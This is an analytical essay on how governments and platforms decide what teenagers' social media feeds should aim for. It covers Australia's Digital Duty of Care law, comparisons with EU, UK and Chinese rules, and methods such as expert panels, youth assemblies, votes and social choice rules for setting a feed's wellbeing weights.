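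Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November. Platforms will have to let users turn algorithms off, according to So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. Legal academics quoted in that article say the law also aims to let people sue platforms whose design harms them. *Australia passes online safety law* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the maximum fine rose from 109 million Australian dollars (US$72 million) in the draft to 5% of global revenue, which would be US$10 billion for a company with revenue of US$200 billion. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

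The effect of a notification will depend on its wording and on which feed people get if they close it without choosing. The Greens' *Greens to take on big tech as Government's social media ban fails* (2026) proposed a simpler rule in April, under which users would have to opt in to an algorithmic feed. Most people keep the feed they are given, so that rule would probably have moved many more of them to an unpersonalised feed.

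The September draft was much stricter for under-16s. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) included recommenders in a list of design features "taken to have negative behavioural impacts". Social media services would have had to keep these features from operating for under-16s as far as was reasonably practicable. A feed would have counted as harmful whatever its actual effect, even if it helped a 15-year-old get to sleep.

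The draft defined a recommender as anything that selects material using information linked to a user's account. Read literally, this includes a chronological feed, because the list of accounts someone follows is linked to their account. It also includes a feed that shows every 14-year-old fewer posts about extreme diets, if the service takes their age from the account. Perhaps the drafters didn't intend either result, but a definition this broad leaves little room for a better feed.

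For older users, the draft was more flexible than the announcement suggested. It let the minister require tools that let people control what kind of content a platform recommends to them. The law firm Mallesons headed its discussion "My feed, my way - or the Minister's way", and the power does give one politician a lot of discretion. But a minister could use it to require more than an off switch, such as a way for a 17-year-old to ask for more posts from friends and fewer about dieting.

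### The claim that engagement falls by half

Adam Mosseri, who announced Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" change in 2018 and now runs Instagram, criticised the Australian plan at a press briefing on 10 September. He said engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch off the ranking, and that satisfaction scores also drop sharply, according to a report by Australia's ABC cited by The Next Web. Mosseri was at the briefing to launch a series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms help them explore their interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

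"As much as 50%" is an upper limit rather than an average, and it is a company executive's spoken claim. It would be more useful to know whether the drop lasted and whether these users chose the chronological feed or Instagram assigned it to them at random. People who choose it may already be trying to spend less time on the app.

Even if the figure is accurate, we can't tell from it whether users were worse off, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a shorter session can be good or bad for the user. The Next Web makes a similar objection and points out that Mosseri gave no figures for wellbeing or regret.

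The drop in satisfaction is better evidence for Mosseri's position, since it at least concerns what users think of the feed. But the experiment on Twitter found that adults rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher than the newest tweets. Instagram may be different, because brands and publishers post so often. Schoon (2026), in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, quotes Mosseri as saying that they crowd out creators and friends in a chronological feed. That is a drawback for a teenager who mainly wants to hear from friends, but Instagram could reduce it by offering a chronological feed of friends' posts alone.

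### Naming a good or listing harms

The table compares the four approaches for a 15-year-old.

| Place | What the rules forbid | What good they prescribe | Who sets the aim of her feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Advertising based on profiling, and failing to keep minors safe | None for ranking | The company, though she can refuse profiling |
| UK | Recommending the most harmful kinds of content to children | Best interests, without a ranking target | The company |
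| China | Recommendations that may harm minors or get them addicted | Types of content for each age | The state in part, if minor mode is on |
| Australia | Social media accounts for under-16s | None for ranking | Nobody, if the account rule works |

A government that decides what young people's feeds should promote takes that choice away from a company with a financial interest in it. It can also set clear expectations that a regulator can check, such as whether a ten-year-old's feed closes after an hour and whether it contains any science.

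China's rules are less clear about what is good for children. Officials could interpret "positive guidance" to mean almost anything they want. The categories also describe posts rather than their effects on children, so they don't set a wellbeing target. A video about black holes fits the recommended content for a 12-year-old even if it keeps her awake worrying.

The list also reflects one view of a good childhood. It resembles an objective list theory that gives much weight to knowledge and skills and very little to friendship. Of the three posts in the earlier example, the comedy clip might count as suitable entertainment, but a friend's party photos don't obviously fit any category. Parents who disagree with the list can leave minor mode off, but their child then loses its protections. And when the state that defines positive content also censors its critics, the definition can serve the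 state's interests at the child's expense.

Democratic governments also prescribe what is good for children. Most decide what schools must teach, and few people call that oppressive. But parents can read a curriculum, teachers can adapt it, and children go home at the end of the day. A prescribed feed would extend the state's view of what is good into the evening, when children might otherwise be playing with friends for no particular purpose. If unstructured play is part of a good childhood, the case for leaving that time alone is fairly strong.

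Lists of harms are easier to defend because people with very different views of a good life can agree on them. But none of the three example posts clearly falls under the British or Australian lists, so a company could comply and still rank all three by engagement. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the Australian law also requires platforms to assess risks in writing every year. A platform could complete that assessment without considering whether its feed benefits anyone.

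The Australian draft let the minister, after taking the regulator's advice, add to its list any material that "may cause harm to children". Taylor calls the law a "blank check for political censorship", and the American ambassador objects that large fines for vaguely defined harms will push platforms to censor lawful speech. Both have political reasons to object, but the fines do create that incentive. A company that can lose billions for showing a harmful post and nothing for hiding a helpful one will hide some helpful posts, probably including some about recovering from an eating disorder.

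The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) doubts that the Australian duty would in practice cover risks to democracy or to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, which are central to the EU's Act. If a platform kept 17-year-olds calm by hiding nearly all political news, a European regulator could ask how this affected their right to information, but an Australian regulator would have more trouble finding a reason to object.

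A standard that lists a few serious harms and leaves the positive aim largely to the young person avoids the worst problems of both approaches. The EU guidelines come closest to this, since they forbid some recommendations and give more weight to what minors deliberately say they want. But they let minors choose topics rather than the feed's goal. A 16-year-old can ask for football and block dieting videos, while the company still decides whether the feed should help her sleep, see her friends or stay on the app.

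## Ways to settle a dispute between rival definitions

Suppose a platform let other people help decide what a 15-year-old's feed should do for her. Well-informed people would still disagree. Some might want it to strengthen her friendships, some to make her readier to seek support, and others to keep her calm. Engineers could include all three by splitting the predicted benefit, b, into parts:

b = (f × effect on friendship) + (s × effect on support-seeking) + (c × effect on calm)

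The weights f, s and c add up to 1, and people who disagree about the target can express their disagreement as different values for these weights. The table gives scores for the three example posts with λ at 1 and the same effects on calm and support as before. The effects on friendship are also invented: +0.4 for the party photos, +0.1 for the account of living with anxiety and 0 for the comedy clip.

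| Post | Friendship only | Support only | Calm only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, party photos | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| B, living with anxiety | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| C, comedy clip | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Each target ranks a different post first. Giving the targets equal weight, which looks like a fair compromise, partly cancels out their effects here and returns the posts to the order that engagement alone would give them. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and there are at least five ways to do it.

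### Expert panels

Experts can often predict a feed's effects on teenagers better than other people can. YouTube's *Youth and Families Advisory Committee* lists 13 active members, from fields such as child development and children's media, who have advised the company since 2018. YouTube worked with them and other specialists to determine which videos are good or bad for teenagers, and its *Best practices for teen content* lists the resulting principles. Under these principles, high-quality videos are fun, inspire curiosity, deepen interests, build life skills or give credible information about wellbeing. YouTube changed its product to recommend such videos more to teenagers.

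The experts described the good videos, but company staff still have to build a model that recognises those videos and decide how much to boost them.

Experts also have no special authority over tradeoffs. A trial could show that a feed made teenagers calmer and less sociable, but not whether that tradeoff was worthwhile. Experts' jobs may also affect their answers, since a clinician mostly meets teenagers who are ill. One of YouTube's principles is that mental health videos should draw on expert sources. This is a sensible protection against bad advice, but it could also favour a psychologist's video over a peer's account of living with anxiety.

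Some experts leave the definition to users. The working group described in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) defined long-term value through users' considered preferences, but it still chose one theory of wellbeing over others.

A panel's sponsor can also narrow the dispute by choosing the question. In 2025 the president of the European Commission asked for a panel to consider child safety online, including possible age restrictions. According to the European Commission, young people and experts met three times between March and June 2026. e-Enfance's *European panel recommendations on the protection of minors online* reports that the panel made 39 recommendations, including restrictions on some services for under-13s. The Bundesjugendring, a German youth federation, objected, arguing in *Recommendations from the European “Special Panel on Child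 Safety Online”* that governments should regulate platforms and actively involve young people instead of excluding them.

### Each user's own choice

If each user sets f, s and c, no group's definition has to apply to everyone. Bluesky already lets people subscribe to different feed algorithms, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note, and researchers have built systems that rerank posts by a user's stated values. In October 2026 YouTube began letting American viewers save three custom feeds, or eight if they pay for Premium, according to AIR Media-Tech's *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates*.

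A platform could offer such choices and then mostly ignore them. The Council on Technology and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a model bill that would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to follow the preferences users express.

Stray argues that user control is essential but insufficient, for three reasons. Most people keep the defaults, the few controls people can manage can't express a nuanced idea of wellbeing, and choices that are good for each person can add up to a bad result for everyone. Suppose Maya chooses calm and her friend Zoe chooses friendship. Maya's feed hides Zoe's post about her parents' divorce, so Maya gets the quiet evening she asked for but doesn't reply to Zoe.

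### Surveys and votes

Survey respondents could divide 100 points among the three targets. If the average answer were 50 for friendship, 30 for support and 20 for calm, engineers could set f, s and c at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. People could also vote to choose between complete sets of weights.

In December 2012, Facebook gave users seven days to vote on changes to its terms and its Data Use Policy. Researchers later cited that policy as users' consent to the emotional contagion experiment. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reports that 668,872 people voted and 88% of them wanted to keep the existing policies. But the result was binding only if more than 30% of users voted, which would have taken over 300 million votes. Facebook adopted the new policies and stopped holding votes on its policies, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance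 Vote*.

Facebook's concern about turnout was reasonable, since fewer than one user in a thousand voted and those who did probably cared about privacy more than most. But Facebook could still have learned what users thought by surveying a random sample of 1,000, which would have estimated their views to within about three percentage points.

Most people also answer surveys quickly, without hearing the arguments, and the average can override a minority with more at stake. If 5% of teenagers have an anxiety disorder, their answers will barely move the weights. Parents would outvote teenagers in a ballot of all adults and teenagers, even though the teenagers have to use the feed.

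### Assemblies that include minors

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence and discuss it before they decide. Poland held its first national youth assembly in March 2025. According to Gem's *Poland's first youth citizens' assembly*, the organisers picked schools at random and then pupils at random within them, because teachers tend to choose their favourites. The assembly had 32 members aged 14 to 19, though Adam Mickiewicz University's *Observing the first Youth Citizens’ Assembly in Poland* gives the ages as 15 to 18.

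The assembly's members considered which online content is harmful and what rules would protect young people's wellbeing. At first they waited for someone to call on them, as in class, but by the last day nearly all of them were speaking up. The Ministry of Digital Affairs had agreed in advance to respond in public, but had not yet done so when Gem wrote. The ministry was already doing some of what the assembly proposed, and took this as a sign that its programmes weren't reaching teenagers. The assembly advised a government rather than a company, so no platform had to change its product.

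Meta has run much larger exercises, which it calls community forums. In the biggest, in December 2022, it asked 6,488 people in 32 countries how far companies are responsible for preventing bullying in virtual reality. Meta said beforehand, in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), that the recommendations would be non-binding but that it would publish the results and a response. Meta says this forum played a direct role in one product change, a tool called mute assist that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. None of the five forums Meta lists from 2022 to 2025 was about what a feed should aim for.

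TikTok's youth council is smaller and more directly involved with the product. It began in 2023 with 15 teenagers aged 14 to 18 from nine countries. Blum-Ross, TikTok's global head of youth safety by design, says they commented on parental controls, a screen-time feature and the app's safety pages for teenagers, but mentions no change to ranking. A safeguarding agency helped select the members, so they weren't a random sample.

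An assembly could look at the same evening's posts ranked in several ways and choose the order it would accept as a default for 13-year-olds. Engineers could then work out which weights come closest to producing that order, since the assembly couldn't usefully debate whether λ should be 0.4 or 0.6. Members could also set limits, such as never hiding a close friend's posts.

A survey of 32 people would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so an 18 to 14 vote in an assembly of that size would be weak evidence of what other teenagers in the country think. The assembly's authority has to come mainly from its reasoning, which depends on good briefing materials and enough time. Canada's youth assembly on AI had 100 in-person participants and took seven months, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI Presents Policy Recommendations for AI and Online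 Harms Governance in Canada* (2026). The Polish organisers received $115,000 in seed funding, which a large platform could easily afford.

Adults may dominate an assembly that mixes ages. Ina, the youngest member of a mostly adult assembly on schools in Austria, recalls in DemocracyNext's *Children and young people’s assemblies* being excited to be chosen but frustrated by the end. Letting minors meet separately first would probably help.

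### Agreement only on harms

People who can't agree on f, s and c may still agree on what a feed shouldn't do. In 2023 YouTube and its advisory committee identified types of video that may be harmless when seen once but a problem for some teenagers when seen repeatedly, such as videos that idealise certain bodies or fitness levels and videos that show intimidation. YouTube then began limiting repeated recommendations of these videos to American teenagers. Such a rule works as a cap in the last pass over the feed, so it needs no benefit term.

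As with the British and Australian lists of harms, a platform can still use engagement to rank everything the cap allows. The list can also grow until it amounts to a view of the good life. YouTube's current list of low-quality themes includes "Wealth Obsession And Misconceptions". Limiting get-rich-quick schemes protects teenagers from fraud, but a limit on videos that glorify wealth is partly a judgement about what teenagers should want, and some families would reject it.

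### A vote that goes in circles

Even a well-run vote may fail to produce a winner. Suppose teenagers, parents and clinicians each have one vote and rank the three targets as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Friendship | Support | Calm |
| Parents | Calm | Friendship | Support |
| Clinicians | Support | Calm | Friendship |

Teenagers and parents prefer friendship to support, so friendship wins that vote two to one. Support beats calm with the votes of teenagers and clinicians, but calm beats friendship with the votes of parents and clinicians. Whichever target is chosen, two of the three groups would have preferred the same alternative.

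If the chair holds two votes in a row, the order decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship or support | Friendship | Friendship or calm | Calm |
| Support or calm | Support | Support or friendship | Friendship |
| Calm or friendship | Calm | Calm or support | Support |

The target left out of the first vote always wins. A company that wanted friendship to win, perhaps because messages from friends bring people back to the app, could hold the vote between support and calm first. It could then truthfully say that a majority had backed the winner of each vote.

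A Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, doesn't help here, because each target gets three points. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble is general. With three or more options, no rule can turn people's rankings into a consistent group ranking and always meet four conditions:

- it works for any set of rankings;
- if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group;
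- the group's choice between A and B depends only on how people rank those two;
- no one person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow's theorem shows that every voting rule goes wrong for some sets of rankings. Voting is still useful, because in many real disputes one option would beat all the others. But a company that defends its choice of target by saying that people voted for it also has to justify the voting rule and the order of the votes.

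### Scores instead of rankings

Rankings don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose the groups also rate each target from 0 to 10:

| Group | Friendship | Support | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Parents | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Clinicians | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Friendship has the highest total. Support has the highest minimum, so it wins under a rule that protects whoever is worst off.

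Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, apply such rules to recommenders. They see a platform as an ecosystem of users, creators and sellers whose interests partly conflict. A social choice function is a rule for choosing an outcome given what everyone would get from it. If uᵢ(π) is the long-run benefit to person i under ranking policy π, and π₀ is the present feed, three such rules are:

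- Utilitarian: choose the policy with the largest total, Σ uᵢ(π).
- Maxmin: choose the policy with the largest minimum uᵢ(π).
- Limited regret: choose the largest total among policies under which nobody loses more than r, so that uᵢ(π₀) − uᵢ(π) ≤ r for everyone.

Engineers would predict the benefits under many combinations of f, s, c and λ, then keep the combination that does best by the chosen rule.

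To add scores, a company has to assume that a point means the same for everyone. If the clinicians gave support 10 and friendship 0, instead of 7 and 2, support would win by 19 to 17. The company couldn't tell whether they felt strongly or were exaggerating to get their way. Outside simple cases, no reasonable rule removes every incentive to misreport. Boutilier and colleagues think the incentive often matters little in practice, because it is hard to know which lie would help. That is plausible for millions of users but less so for three organised groups.

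A maxmin rule requires the company to know who is worst off, and the table is misleading about that. A clinician's low score for friendship is an opinion about what is good for teenagers, and the clinician won't suffer if friendship wins. The people to protect are teenagers who are already lonely or ill, so the company would have to identify them and measure how each feed affects them. Maxmin can also give up a large benefit to nearly everyone for a tiny benefit to the worst-off person. A limit on regret seems a better protection, although it treats the present feed as a fair starting point.

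Letting each user choose avoids comparing one person's benefit with another's, as long as the choice affects only the user who makes it. It still requires users who understand the options, a default for those who don't choose, and a rule for cases like Zoe's.

Some benefits are possible only if the platform considers users together. Suppose a creator makes videos for teenagers with a rare illness and will give up if too few people watch. The platform could keep the creator making videos by also showing them to people who would slightly prefer something else. No user would bring this about by adjusting their own settings. Boutilier and colleagues use a simplified example of this kind, in which one group of users gains a lot and another loses a little.

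Boutilier and colleagues, who work at Google, call the choice of social choice function "the elephant in the room". They ask who should help shape it and who should have the final say, but don't answer. They recommend tools that simulate the effects of different functions, so that people could at least see what they were choosing.

### Involving the people affected

Stray partly answers the question of who should take part. A company that optimises for a group's wellbeing is acting on that group's behalf, so its members should have a say. Designers also can't otherwise know which parts of wellbeing matter most to the group or how to weigh them. Stray proposes that companies identify and involve the affected community, choose a measure with them, use it to manage staff or train the algorithm, then check the results and adapt. Stray found no record that Facebook or YouTube had consulted the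 intended beneficiaries of their best-known changes.

Identifying the community means choosing who counts. For a teenager's feed, the community would certainly include teenagers, including some who have left the app, and probably parents and the people whose posts the feed demotes.

People affected by a system can help build it as well as being consulted about it. Stray and colleagues describe a food charity whose donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, based on factors such as driving time and neighbourhood poverty. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. The researchers who ran the project reported that food went where it was more needed and that people thought the new system was fairer.

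A platform could try the same with models of what teenagers, parents and clinicians want. But the charity's members agreed on the basic aim of feeding people and could see where the food went. People can't see a ranking weaken a friendship in the same way, so they would find it harder to notice that their model's votes were poor.

### What makes a decision legitimate

People may accept a target they voted against if they think the decision was made fairly, but they first need to know what the target is. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the weights in their formulas, their measures of long-term value and the internal metrics they use to judge product teams. The internal metrics matter because a company could publish a large weight on friendship while rewarding its staff for increasing the time users spend on the app.

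The company should also give reasons that people with different views of wellbeing could accept. Nearly anyone can weigh a reason like "Teenagers slept better with this feed, and most who tried both preferred it", whereas "Friendship is the highest good" will persuade only those who already believe it. The company should tell participants what became of their advice. In *Teens, Algorithms, and a Seat at the Table*, Nyhan, Doherty and colleagues held focus groups with 87 Irish teenagers aged 15 to 18. One 16-year-old boy felt he was "just a number in their system". The teenagers wanted a role in governing platforms and proof that their input changed something.

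Teenagers and creators need a way to appeal. YouTube warns creators that its principles may affect how their videos perform with teenagers, but its guidance describes no way to appeal if YouTube misjudges a video. A teenager should be able to challenge a limit on her own feed, and a youth organisation should be able to challenge the wellbeing target.

The decision should also be open to revision. The Council on Technology and Social Cohesion reports that the model bill calls for public holdout tests, so that outsiders can evaluate each change against a comparison group. Whoever chooses the target could state in advance which findings would lead them to reconsider it, such as a rise in anxiety after six months.

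Independence from revenue is the hardest condition to meet. A company shouldn't choose the members, write the question and then decide whether to act on the answer. Paying members is fine, as TikTok does with its teenage advisers, because otherwise only people who could afford to work unpaid would take part. But someone outside the company should control the money and the appointments. The Polish assembly was more independent, because its seed funding came from a democracy programme and it had the ministry's promise before it began.

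Companies do sometimes accept a loss. Facebook estimated that changes to its video recommendations in late 2017 cut time on the platform by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. But in *Levers of Change* (Lenhart and Owens, 2021), company staff said that bad publicity, civil society and regulators, and the fear of them, did most to change companies' behaviour. A purely advisory procedure will therefore probably have little effect on a target that makes money unless a regulator can require the company to respond.

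### Whether a fair procedure can choose a bad target

One objection is that a good procedure can't make a wrong target right. Suppose an assembly meets all the conditions above and chooses calm as the feed's target. The feed then hides whatever frightens anxious teenagers, and they stop going to parties and speaking in class. The assembly's fairness doesn't make them any better off.

A fair procedure can choose the wrong target, but people who disagree about wellbeing need some way to decide what the feed will do tomorrow. Telling them to choose the correct target doesn't help, because each side thinks it already has. A fair procedure gives the losing side a reason to accept the result for now, much as people obey a tax law they think is mistaken while they campaign to change it. It can also help uncover a mistake if trials measure avoidance as well as calm and teenagers can report what they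 have stopped doing.

Stray writes that appropriate values for AI systems must come from deliberation in society, because nobody can derive them from first principles. It is reasonable for society to decide, but deliberation alone doesn't make a target good, since a whole society can deliberate and still be wrong about what is good for its children.

There should be limits on what any procedure can decide. No majority should be able to hide information about abuse from a child who needs it, or keep a feed running after good trials show that it seriously harms some of its users. The procedure can be less demanding where people can easily opt out of a bad choice. A company that offers adults a calm feed with an obvious off switch may need only to be honest about it and test it. A default for 13-year-olds needs a much more demanding procedure, because few of them will ever change it.
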